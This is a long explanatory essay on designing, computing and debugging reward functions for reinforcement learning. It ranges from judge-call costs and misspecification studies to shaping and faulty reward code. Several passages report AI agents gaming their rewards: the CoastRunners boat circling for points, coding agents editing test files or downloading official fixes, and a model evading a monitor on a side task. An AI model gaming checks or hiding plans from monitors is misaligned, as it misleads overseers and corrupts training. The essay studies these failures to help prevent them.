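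Scoring with rubrics is slow because it takes many calls to the judge model. Yazdani and colleagues scored 256 answers per update on about 30 criteria each, or roughly 7,700 calls, and judging took 24 minutes. Their settings list a concurrency of 8. If that means eight calls at a time, each call took about 1.5 seconds, and allowing 64 at a time would cut the judging time to 3 minutes. But the judge was a commercial model, and its provider's rate limits already blocked 739 requests in one medical update. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) also attributes part of its grading time to slow responses and limits on simultaneous requests.

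Training time doesn't always grow in proportion to the number of judge calls. *EvoRubrics* (2026) quadrupled its judge calls, but training took only 78% longer, partly because the calls ran in parallel.

Grading's small share of training time can grow when other stages become faster. After Gao and colleagues sped up generation by postponing the longest answers, code grading's share rose to nearly 22%. Longer attempts reduce the share, and in one *LEGO-RL* run the average attempt doubled in length during training. All the runs in the table used fairly small models. A larger policy usually generates more slowly, so the same grader would take up a smaller share of its training time.

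### Running the expensive part less often

A staged grader runs a fast check first and a slow one only on attempts that pass. If the fast check takes a seconds, the slow one takes b seconds and a fraction p of attempts pass the first, the average time per attempt is a + p × b. With a 2-second build, a 30-second proof check and 40% of programs building successfully, the average is 14 seconds, compared with 30 for running only the proof check on every attempt. As the policy improves, more programs build and the average rises. When 95% build, it is 30.5 seconds, slightly longer than running the proof check alone.

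*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses this order for programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, describes a method that rewards good reasoning only when the program passes its tests. This lets the grader skip some calls and prevents a persuasive explanation from making up for broken code.

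Staging the checks loses information about failures. If a program fails to build because of one missing bracket, its score doesn't show whether the rest was correct. A fast check can also reject good work. Rechecking rejected answers with the slow check, as *INTELLECT-3* does for maths, guards against this, but the slow check then runs on answers that failed the fast one instead of those that passed.

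Tests for repairs to large programs are slow to run, so some researchers leave them out of the reward. Masud and colleagues describe rewards based instead on how closely a fix resembles the official one. These rewards penalise correct fixes that look different. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a fix that passed every test but scored only 0.468 out of 1 for similarity, because it made the same change in a different form.

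Time limits cap the length of the slowest calls. Gao and colleagues found that about 5% of prompts in their coding runs hit a limit of 30 seconds per test. They replaced it with a limit of 1.5 times the longest time any correct solution had needed so far, with a minimum of 2 seconds and a maximum of 30. If the slowest correct solution took 4 seconds, for example, the grader stops later ones after 6, so even a correct program that needs longer scores zero.

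Scoring only at the end of an episode can replace 1,000 calls with one, but every action then gets the same credit. If a coding agent finds the bug at once, wastes half an hour and then fixes it, training also strengthens whatever led to the wasted half hour. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tries to recover some of the lost detail by having a judge link each criterion to a particular step in the model's reasoning and applying the resulting reward only to that step. A judge can read the whole answer once and return several verdicts, so finer feedback doesn't necessarily need a separate call for every step.

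The remaining option is to judge only some of the criteria. Yazdani and colleagues borrowed a method from exam design. A criterion that every answer meets doesn't help rank the answers, so their software estimates how hard each criterion is and how well it separates good answers from poor ones, then judges the most informative criteria first. On medical questions, judging half the criteria cut judging time from 1,457 to 735 seconds and the time for the whole cycle by 23.5%. Averaged over four datasets, the trained models scored within 0.1 points of models trained the ordinary way with the full rubric. But the new method had beaten ordinary training by 1.7 points when it used every criterion, so judging fewer criteria lost most of that improvement.

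Sampling is less suitable for rare, serious faults. Suppose the programmers of the ten-line coding reward check only one attempt in ten for forbidden edits, and raise the penalty from 0.5 to 5 so that the average stays the same. An attempt with one forbidden edit now loses 5 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise. The standard deviation of that penalty is 1.5, more than the difference in reward between passing every test and passing none. Training would need many more attempts to distinguish the effect of forbidden edits from this noise.

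Samples also go out of date as the policy changes. On one of the summarisation tasks, Ziegler and colleagues compared a model trained on labels collected throughout the run with one trained only on labels for the original model's texts. People preferred the former 71% of the time.

A smaller judge can take less time per call. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with 1.7 billion parameters used 8,046 seconds of judging time over a run, compared with 84,662 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts. But smaller judges aren't always faster. In *RISED* (2026), the smallest of three judges delayed training more than larger ones did, and the results were worse.

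### Rewarding thoughts as they occur

A brain-like AGI could not use most of these savings. If its reward function reads its thoughts, as Byrnes proposes, the function has to run whenever the thoughts change. A coding agent might get one score after 40 minutes of work, but at an illustrative rate of ten thoughts a second, a brain-like AGI's reward function would run 24,000 times in the same period.

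Each call would also have a strict deadline. In Byrnes's account of the brain, the reward arrives while a thought is still active and helps determine whether the system pursues or drops it. At ten thoughts a second, the reward function has a tenth of a second to respond. Extra workers can score many separate attempts at once, but that helps little here because each thought depends on what happened to the one before. The larger judge in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* took almost 10 seconds per answer, about a hundred times too long. If the AGI thought a hundred times faster, the deadline would be a millisecond.

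Programmers could record the thoughts and score them later, as they can with a language model's written chain of thought. But the AGI might already have acted on them by then.

Running time rules out having a slow, careful judge evaluate every thought. A more promising approach is to have a fast learned predictor respond to every thought while slower checks occasionally correct it. Byrnes's Thought Assessors work roughly like this, as did the reward model in OpenAI's 2019 experiments. A short piece of hand-written code that reads such predictors could run in well under a millisecond, so running time probably doesn't rule out Byrnes's design.

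### Goals that nobody has to run

In his 2012 essay *A Formalization of Indirect Normativity*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who later worked on OpenAI's 2019 study, proposed a goal that no computer could evaluate. Instead of listing good things, programmers would specify a process for working out what is good. The process begins with a mathematical model of a particular person's thinking, which a computer could infer from data such as brain recordings. This person hypothetically gets practically unlimited time and computing power to reflect on what an AI should value. The AI's goal is to maximise whatever utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number) the person settles on.

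Nobody could run this process, but Christiano argues that nobody needs to. The definition fixes the answer, and an AI can reason about it the way mathematicians reason about numbers too large to write down. For example, no computer could store all the digits of 7 raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰, but the last digit is 1, because the last digits of powers of 7 repeat in the order 7, 9, 3, 1, and 10¹⁰⁰ is divisible by 4. Similarly, an AI might conclude, without simulating any of the reflection, that the imagined person would rate human extinction very badly.

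This saves the time needed to run the goal but adds time for reasoning about it. The AI needs an estimate for every plan it compares, and careful estimates take time. A person's conclusions after a thousand years of thought may not follow a simple pattern, as powers of 7 do. The AI could be right about extinction but wrong about most of the closer questions, and nobody could check its estimates against the true answer.

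Reinforcement learning also can't train on this definition, because an update needs a score for every attempt. In chess, whether a position is winning with perfect play is a precise question, but no computer can settle it by searching every possible game. AlphaZero's value function can still make a good guess in a fraction of a second, which it learned to do from millions of finished games, each with a score that took almost no time to compute. An AI with Christiano's goal would need a similar supply of fast, correct feedback.

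An AI's designers might train it on mathematics and prediction problems with known answers, and hope the skill carries over to questions about the imagined person. The reward function for that training would have to run, so the usual time limits would apply. It would also reward the AI for answering correctly, which is different from making the AI want what the definition describes.

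## What programmers can write and understand

Programmers can read every line of a reward function and still not know which behaviour will earn the highest total reward. If that behaviour is one they did not want, the mistake is in the function's design rather than its code, because the program computes exactly what they wrote.

### Why reading the code is not enough

*How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, by the reinforcement learning researcher Brad Knox, gives the example of a robot that has to reach a goal square on a grid as quickly as possible. Its programmer gives it 1 point for every move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. This sensible-looking rule lets the robot earn far more points by stepping back and forth than by reaching the goal, which ends the episode. A reward of −1 for every move until the robot reaches the goal works better, because the fastest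 route then has the highest total.

Longer reward functions are harder to predict because their terms interact. Ten weighted terms form 45 pairs, while 40 form 780. Many of these pairs are harmless, for instance when the two terms never apply in the same situation, but someone has to work out which ones. Terms can also interact in groups of three, and 40 terms form 9,880 such groups.

Even with three terms, a reward function's effect on behavior can be hard to predict. Suppose a delivery robot gets 100 points on arrival, loses 1 point for every step, and loses additional points for every step on grass. It can cross a lawn in 10 steps, with steps 4 to 7 on grass, or follow a path that takes 16 steps.

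| Grass penalty | Discount (γ) | Score for the lawn | Score for the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 86 | 84 |
| 2 | None | 82 | 84 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 74.1 | 71.2 |

Doubling the grass penalty makes the path the better choice. Adding a discount of 0.99 makes crossing the lawn better again, even with the same weights, because each step of delay reduces the points for arriving. Without the discount, any grass penalty above 1.5 keeps the robot off the lawn, but with the discount it has to be above about 2.8. These thresholds also depend on the garden. If the path took 20 steps, the penalty would have to exceed 2.5 even without the discount.

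Programmers can also test a reward function by training an agent with it and watching what the agent does, but a test with a weak agent can miss a mistake that a stronger one would exploit. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found that more capable agents often scored higher on the written reward and lower on the true one. In some cases, behaviour changed abruptly once the agent passed a certain level of ability.

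### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, design a reward function. The task was set in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step.

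The reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A simple correct answer was to give 1 whenever the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise. Participants had an hour to choose the numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings, and could train as many agents as time allowed. The ten best submissions would earn a bonus.

Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a function that did not encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout the best policy under their function was not the intended one. Twenty-five of the functions worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners. The software chose a layout at random for each new agent, so a participant could test a function several times without seeing a layout where it failed.

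The main cause was that participants misunderstood how the agent uses the reward numbers. In the interviews, 83% described rating how good each situation was. But the agent maximises the total reward over the whole episode, which also depends on how long it spends in each situation. Only 30% mentioned anything like this.

One participant, for example, gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. This ranks the situations reasonably, but if the food is nine steps from the water, the best policy is to keep drinking and never eat. An agent at the food can eat for roughly ten steps before it gets thirsty, earning about 1 point each time, but it then loses about 1 point on each of the nine steps back. These gains and losses roughly cancel out, whereas an agent that never leaves the water earns 0.3 on most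 steps.

Participants each tried about four different functions by trial and error, and often discarded good ones. Booth and colleagues retested the functions of 22 participants who had tried several and whose final choice worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had rejected a function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant rejected a function that led to 138,092 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes and submitted one that led to 1,031.

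The researchers also tested 5,196 reward functions for this task by computer. They ranked the functions by how well agents did during training, once with a discount of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. One function produced fewer than 21,000 steps without hunger at 0.99 and more than 86,000 at 0.8. A function tuned with one discount may therefore work badly with another. The results depend on how quickly agents learn as well as on which policy is best, so the discount may not have changed the best policy in every case.

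An hour on a toy problem is not a fair test of what a professional team could do in a month. But most practical reward functions have more than four numbers, and the participants used a typical method, trial and error. In a separate survey by the same researchers, 92% of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward function that way.

### Ranking two drives

Published reward functions contain similar mistakes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of them in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount, time step and rules for ending an episode, so the reviewers had to write to the researchers behind the other papers for the missing information. All eight teams that described their design process had used trial and error.

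The review proposes eight sanity checks for reward functions. One tests whether a function ranks two trajectories (records of everything that happened in an attempt) the same way people do. The review uses a pair that everyone should rank the same way. In one trajectory, the car stays parked. In the other, it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nine of the ten functions could be applied to both trajectories, and seven of those gave the crash the higher score.

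A car that earns 1 point for each of four stretches of road and loses 1 for crashing ends with 3 points, which is more than the 0 a parked car gets. One of the seven reward functions, published by Min and colleagues in 2019, gives up to 1 point per time step for speed and subtracts 10 for a collision, so ten steps at top speed offset the penalty for one collision.

Another check measures how much risk a function tolerates. It finds the probability p of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

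G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

If arriving scores 10, parking 0 and crashing −50, driving scores better than parking as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. By the reviewers' rough estimate, under all nine reward functions driving could score better than parking even if the car crashed more often than a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Under the strictest function, driving still scored better when the car crashed 2,000 times as often as such a driver. One of the nine functions was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

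To tolerate only one crash in a million trips, the function in this example would need a larger penalty, about 10 million points. That might prevent a beginner from learning to drive, because it crashes constantly and would learn to stay parked instead. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

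Checks like these take little compute because they don't require training an agent. But each one finds a flaw only if someone thinks of the right pair of trajectories. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that checking by hand whether a function encourages any undesired behaviour is impractical for something as complex as driving. It found no comprehensive automatic method.

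### A score for agreement

A later project turned the ranking check into a number. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, call it the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories, the reward function ranks the same ones, and the software compares the two orders pair by pair. If there are no ties, the coefficient is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

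It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. A fuller version of the formula adjusts for ties.

In the ten-line coding reward example, the designers would probably rank the four attempts, from best to worst, as the honest fix, the slow partial fix, giving up, and the fix that edits a test file. The function agrees with this ranking on five of the six pairs of attempts, but it puts giving up above the slow partial fix. The coefficient is therefore (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Applying the time penalty only to attempts that pass every test raises it to 1, though a fifth attempt might reveal another mistake.

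The coefficient helped people choose between reward functions. In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners saw a ranking of 12 episodes, then picked the better of two ready-made functions for the food-and-water task. They chose the function that trained better agents 65% of the time from the functions alone, 93% with the coefficient, and 95% with the coefficient and a chart of the rankings. They also reported less mental effort with the coefficient. They took about half as long with it, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the times excluded ranking the episodes. The ranking came from the task's performance measure, so it was probably more consistent than a real expert's would be.

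Writing a function from scratch is harder. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. Everyone could see how their weights scored pairs of recorded landings and which landing in each pair an expert preferred. Six also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient. Agents trained with their functions landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were small and results varied widely within them, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

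Participants still adjusted the weights many times with the coefficient, an average of 44 times compared with 50 without it. Muslimani and colleagues then trained a reward model from the expert's preferences instead, which removes the hand-tuning but also the readable weights.

### Hint rewards

Many extra terms in reward functions are hints about how to do the task. A robot rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may never get there by chance, and so have nothing to learn from. Programmers therefore add points for signs of progress, which is called reward shaping. In the driving review, at least 13 of the 19 functions included such hints, such as points for staying near the centre of the lane or overtaking other cars. Programmers may also add hints out of habit. In the food-and-water study, 97% of participants added them, although every algorithm on offer could learn the task without any.

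An agent can earn more reward from a hint than from doing the task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race, even though it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way.

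Human players already want to finish, so the targets presumably help guide them around the course. The agent's only goal was to score points, so hitting targets was its whole task. The scoring rule was easy to read, but to foresee the result, the researchers would also have had to know about the lagoon and how quickly its targets reappeared.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are safe to add. The programmer first gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher nearer the goal. The hint for moving from situation s to situation s′ is then

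F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount. Adding any hint of this form leaves the best policy unchanged.

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted hints add up to γᵀΦ(final situation) − Φ(starting situation), because every potential in between is added once and subtracted once. If the final situation has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(starting situation). The hints therefore change the score of every attempt from the same start by the same amount, so the attempts keep the same ranking.

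*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the theorem, illustrates this with a bicycle. The rider moves along a row of positions, losing 1 point for each move and earning 100 for the final move into the goal. If the programmer adds 3 points for every forward move before the last, a step forwards earns 2 points and a step back loses 1. The rider can then earn 1 point per round trip by riding back and forth indefinitely, which is worth more than reaching the goal. If the programmer instead gives the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forwards still adds 3 points, but a step back subtracts 3. A round trip then loses 2 points, the same as without the added points.

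In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In CoastRunners, a potential based on distance along the course would have removed the reward for circling, because the boat would lose on one half of each circle whatever it gained on the other.

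Conversely, the theorem shows that any hint without this form can make a worse policy score best, unless the programmers know something more about the task that rules this out. Some other hints are harmless in a particular task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in each task. But *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a simple case in which slightly confusing a means with an end makes the trained behaviour very bad by the true reward.

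Safe hints preserve the best policy, but a training run of limited length may not find it. They also require a useful potential. According to Klassen, a good potential approximates how much reward lies ahead from each situation, which is easy to estimate on a small grid but hard in traffic. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that for several learning algorithms, these hints have the same effect as using the potentials to set the learner's initial estimates, so they only give the learner a head start.

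Knox recommends writing the true reward first, adding any hints as a separate function and plotting both totals during training. If the total with hints rises while the true reward falls, the programmers can see that the agent is exploiting the hints. The reviewers found hints in eight driving papers that they studied in detail, and none of the eight described this separation.

### Keeping a reward function understandable

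Removing terms can make a reward function easier to understand. Going from ten terms to five reduces the number of pairs of terms from 45 to 10. Terms that measure the same thing are good candidates for removal. For example, a driving reward might penalise both collisions and repair costs, which counts damage to the car twice. However, removing a term for something that matters means the function no longer accounts for it. Without a term for passenger comfort, an agent can gain time by accelerating and braking hard. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* shows that simplifications of a reward function that seem natural often still allow reward hacking.

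Programmers can also choose rewards whose total has a plain meaning. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the expected total is the probability of winning. For driving, Knox and colleagues propose measuring everything in money, which turns the weights into prices that people can discuss one at a time, though someone still has to decide on a price for an injury.

A third approach divides the work by environment. Programmers can often easily find weights that work in one environment, but changing them to suit a second breaks the behaviour in the first. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward function for each environment. Their software then calculates which single set of weights would best account for all these functions, on the assumption that each produces roughly the right behaviour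 in its own environment.

One study compared designing a reward function for one environment at a time with designing it for all of them together. It tested 30 people on a grid task and 60 on a simulated robot arm that had to avoid a person and a vase. Participants moved sliders until the robot followed a route shown on the screen. Working on one environment at a time took 51.4% less time on average. In new environments, it also reduced the gap between the true reward the robot earned and the best possible by 69.8%.

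The advantage of designing a reward separately for each environment depends on being able to split the problem. In follow-up tests with five features, separate design helped most when each environment contained three or four of them. When every environment contained all five, it did about as well as the ordinary method. With three, seven or nine environments instead of five, the time saved was no longer statistically significant. The participants also knew the correct route in advance, which designers often don't. Programmers also have to trust the calculation that produced the combined weights, because nobody wrote those weights by hand.

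That calculation comes from an earlier idea, inverse reward design, which treats the written reward function as evidence of what its designers want rather than as a definition of it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot whose designer trains it on dirt and grass and forgets that lava exists. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot can infer that the designer might have intended a large penalty.

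The method assumes that designers are more likely to write a function if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written function | intended function) ∝ exp(β × R)

Here R is the average intended reward of the behaviour that the written function produces in training, and β represents how competent the designer is. The robot uses this to infer a range of possible intentions.

How the robot uses that range matters as much as the inference. Suppose a shortcut over two squares of lava saves 4 points of travel time, and the robot considers weights of −10, 0 and 10 per square equally likely. A robot that plans for the average weight, 0, takes the shortcut, while one that plans for the worst case goes around because it expects to lose 20 points on the lava and gain only 4.

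In the experiments, robots that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning entered lava less often than robots that followed the written function literally, even when they had no lava detector and received only raw sensor readings. Both kinds of robot did worse when a program first sorted each square into a known type of terrain. The program sometimes labelled lava as the target, which led the literal robots into it. For the robots using inverse reward design, the sorting made it harder to infer the intended weights from the sensor readings and to judge how uncertain those weights were.

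The method has so far worked only in small settings. The robot has to solve a planning problem for many possible reward functions, which is slow in a complex environment. The experiments used only weighted sums of features, and the robot cannot infer what the designer wants if no such sum expresses it. The simple model of human error leaves out systematic mistakes, such as rating situations instead of totals. Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, so it would go around an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot ask its designers in such cases.

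## How faults in reward code are found and missed

Programmers can choose a sensible reward function and still make a mistake when they code it. In most software, a serious bug soon causes a crash or a result that looks wrong. A bug in reward code is easier to miss because the code only has to return a number, and an incorrect reward between 0 and 1 looks as plausible as the correct one.

### Why training hides the fault

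Training tends to raise the average score even when the reward function is faulty. Suppose a maths grader accepts any answer that contains the correct number. A model that solves 30% of the problems learns to list several guesses. Its score climbs to 80%, which looks like progress in maths on a chart.

A fault that holds the score down is easier to notice but hard to trace, because a disappointing training run can have many causes. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Engstrom and colleagues, in which small details in the code of one popular RL algorithm affected performance more than the choice of algorithm did. This helps explain why the KwaiKAT team spent so long tuning its learning algorithm when the problem was in its environment.

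Training a model is also a slow way to test a program. A full run in *LEGO-RL* had 126 updates of about an hour each, which adds up to more than five days. The team ran each main configuration only once, so it doesn't know how much the results vary by chance. A fault that lowered the results by two or three percentage points could be mistaken for chance variation.

The same team found two silent faults in its own training software. The model being trained is a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token (a word or part of a word) through only a few of its many sub-networks. The software records which sub-networks each token used so that the update can use them again. One fault was in an early version, where the record was off by one position and the update sent every token through the sub-networks chosen for its neighbour. Nothing crashed and the feature appeared to work, but the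 correlation between the probabilities calculated during recording and during the update was 0.75, compared with 0.995 when the feature was off and 0.999 after the repair. The team could identify the fault only by comparing the recorded choices directly with the model's own.

In the other case, a memory buffer was about four times too small. The code wrote zeros for whatever did not fit instead of reporting an error, and it had captured only 24% of the choices by the time the team found out. Reward code that returns 0 after a crash hides the crash in the same way.

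### Collections of faults

Researchers collect real bugs to learn which kinds occur and to test tools for finding them. *AIFaultBench* (Shah, Rahman and Khomh, 2026) contains 770 bugs from 105 AI software projects in six categories, one of which is reinforcement learning (RL). Nikanjam and colleagues published a taxonomy of real faults in deep RL (RL with neural networks) in 2022. A year later, Tambon and colleagues published RLMutation, a set of standard ways to insert such faults into a working program.

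Rachum and colleagues draw on both for EvalXRL, a proposed benchmark. It gives a coding agent a deliberately broken RL agent and a tool meant to explain what RL agents do. The coding agent can use the tool repeatedly, change the code and retrain. Its score is how well the repaired RL agent performs.

One of the planned environments is a grid of 36 squares, where a large treasure is worth 10 points, a small one 1, and a pit −5. Four of the planned faults affect how the agent values these rewards.

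| Fault | Change to the program | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Cuts large rewards down to a fixed maximum | The agent has no reason to prefer large treasures |
| Imbalance | Makes a large treasure worth 1.5 instead of 10 | The agent stays near small treasures |
| Short-sighted discount | Sets γ to 0.3 instead of 0.99 | The agent settles for whatever is close |
| Badly chosen step penalty | Charges for movement | The agent hovers near small treasures |

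A programmer could read any of these lines without noticing a problem. Clipping is a standard technique, and the discount looks harmless until someone works out an example. With γ at 0.3, a large treasure three steps away is worth 10 × 0.3² = 0.9, which is less than a small treasure one step away. With γ at 0.99, the large treasure is worth 9.8.

The benchmark has no results yet, because Rachum and colleagues published the design before running a pilot. The earlier work they cite has mixed results. In a 2021 study by Olson and colleagues, an agent that played the video game Space Invaders could not see its own ship. The share of non-experts who identified this flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they viewed game images altered so that the agent chose differently. But in a 2026 benchmark on uncovering hidden problems in language models, tools that did well on their own often failed to help an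 AI investigator.

Fault injection also needs a reliable way to tell whether a fault matters. *BuggyMLE* (2026), which has a language model insert bugs into ordinary machine-learning code, keeps a bug only if automated checks confirm that it changes performance. Such checks are harder for reward code, where the faulty reward may be the only measure of performance available. EvalXRL avoids this problem by scoring the repaired agent with a second, untouched copy of the environment, but real training usually has no such copy.

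### Faults in coding rewards

*LEGO-RL* lists six ways its coding rewards went wrong during development. The percentages in the table are from before the team added its defences.

| Fault | How often | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the project's saved history | 4.6–20.5% | Hide the history while the agent works and restore it for grading |
| Agent downloads the official fix | 1.9% | Restrict the network from a separate process that the agent cannot change |
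| Agent edits test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and reverse any edits |
| Grader applies the official fix itself | 2.5% | Remove the affected tasks and flag suspicious scores during training |
| Grader needs the internet | Not measured | Package everything the grader needs with the task |
| Project is only partly built | Not measured | Stop and report an error instead of a score of 0 |

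The grader and build faults can make the score wrong even when the agent has done nothing wrong. The strangest of these is a grader that applies the official fix. Coding tasks of this kind come from real projects whose maintainers have already fixed the bug, and whoever builds the environment needs that fix to check that the tests work. If the step that applies it stays in the grading script, the tests pass whatever the agent did. In a pool of 20,000 tasks, 2.5% is 500 tasks.

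This fault barely changes the average score. If an agent solves half of the sound tasks and automatically passes the other 2.5%, its average is 0.975 × 0.5 + 0.025 = 0.5125, about one percentage point too high. Because every attempt at such a task scores 1, the policy learns nothing from it and the computing time is wasted. The fault would do more harm if the official fix failed to apply to files the agent had already changed. An agent that did nothing would then pass while one that fixed the bug might fail, and training would favour doing nothing.

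The team screened 36,884 candidate tasks before training. Simple rules reduced these to 22,806, and checks of the build and the grader removed another 1,125. A model then tried each remaining task four times, and the team kept 2,699 tasks that the model had solved one, two or three times.

The four-attempt filter is meant to select tasks of suitable difficulty, but it also removes graders that always pass or always fail. It is much worse at removing unreliable graders. A grader that returned 0 or 1 at random would give mixed results on four attempts 87.5% of the time (1 − 2 × (1/2)⁴), so its task would usually look suitable. Grading the same saved attempt several times would expose such a grader, because the score should not change. Packaging the grader's software with the task removes one cause of this unreliability. The team kept this change even though it made grading about a second slower.

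Other faults appeared only during training. In one run, the validation score, measured on separate tasks, fell from 0.556 to 0.150. The task set-up was failing, so only 60 of 172 attempts had reached the tests, but the lower score made it look as if the policy had got worse. If the other 112 attempts scored 0, that alone would have reduced the score to about 0.19. In another run, all 1,024 attempts ended after a single turn because the software could not interpret the model's commands. Both faults were easy to identify once someone looked at how the attempts had ended, which the average score does not show.

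### Reward code that could read the model's reasoning

A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, can include a plan to cheat. If the reward depends on this text, training may teach the model to leave out the plan and still cheat. Anthropic therefore tries not to use the chain of thought when calculating rewards.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that a technical error had let reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of RL episodes for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The affected environments involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science, engineering and maths tasks. In some cases the chain of thought reached the reward models. The same error had affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

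It was not the first such error. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes two earlier cases in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought). One fault exposed chains of thought while Anthropic was training Opus 4.6, affecting less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Chains of thought also influenced the training of the older Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to prevent this.

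Before training, Anthropic checks its environments for ways to cheat and for rewards that don't match the instructions. It says these checks found numerous problems, which it fixed, but missed others. It has not measured how effective the checks are. During training, Anthropic also runs monitors that look for bad behaviour in the episodes. These monitors were poorly suited to finding this fault, because a transcript doesn't show which parts of it the reward code received.

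Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after the first error. It estimates that noticing the larger fault in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that building a process to catch faulty environments fairly reliably before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. It guesses, in what it calls wild speculation, that many groups were writing environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake. It adds that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on reading chains of thought, so the errors may not reflect how carefully the company handles its main safeguards.

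In April, Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had significantly affected how Mythos Preview reasons. In one test, a model has to carry out a side task without a monitor noticing. On attempts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The increase could mean that training taught the model to control what it writes, but it could also reflect Mythos Preview's far greater general capability.

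Anthropic's August risk report, quoted and discussed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), gives lower bounds for the share of each model's training episodes affected by the leaks: 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 0.2% for Opus 4.6, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8, and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Several times, Anthropic believed it had removed almost every leak and then found more. According to Mowshowitz, the company now thinks the leaks made Mythos Preview's chain of thought substantially less useful for monitoring. Anthropic aims to bring the share below 0.1% with new controls, according to a news item on the trading platform Webull. In September, Anthropic said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage bad behaviour.

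OpenAI made a similar mistake. Some of its judge models could read the chains of thought of the models they were scoring, including in 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found this by building an automatic detector for such access and applying it to past training runs. Redwood Research discusses the case in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

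### What a random check can find

Redwood Research suggests inspecting exactly what the reward code received in 100 random episodes. If a fraction f of episodes is faulty, and the reviewer recognises the fault whenever it is there, the chance that n random episodes all miss it is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If a fault occurs in 8% of episodes, the chance that it appears in none of 100 randomly chosen episodes is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. The chance of missing a fault rises quickly for rarer faults.

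| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 episodes miss the fault | Episodes needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.02% | 36 |
| 2.7% | 6.5% | 110 |
| 0.2% | 82% | About 1,500 |
| 0.01% | 99% | About 30,000 |

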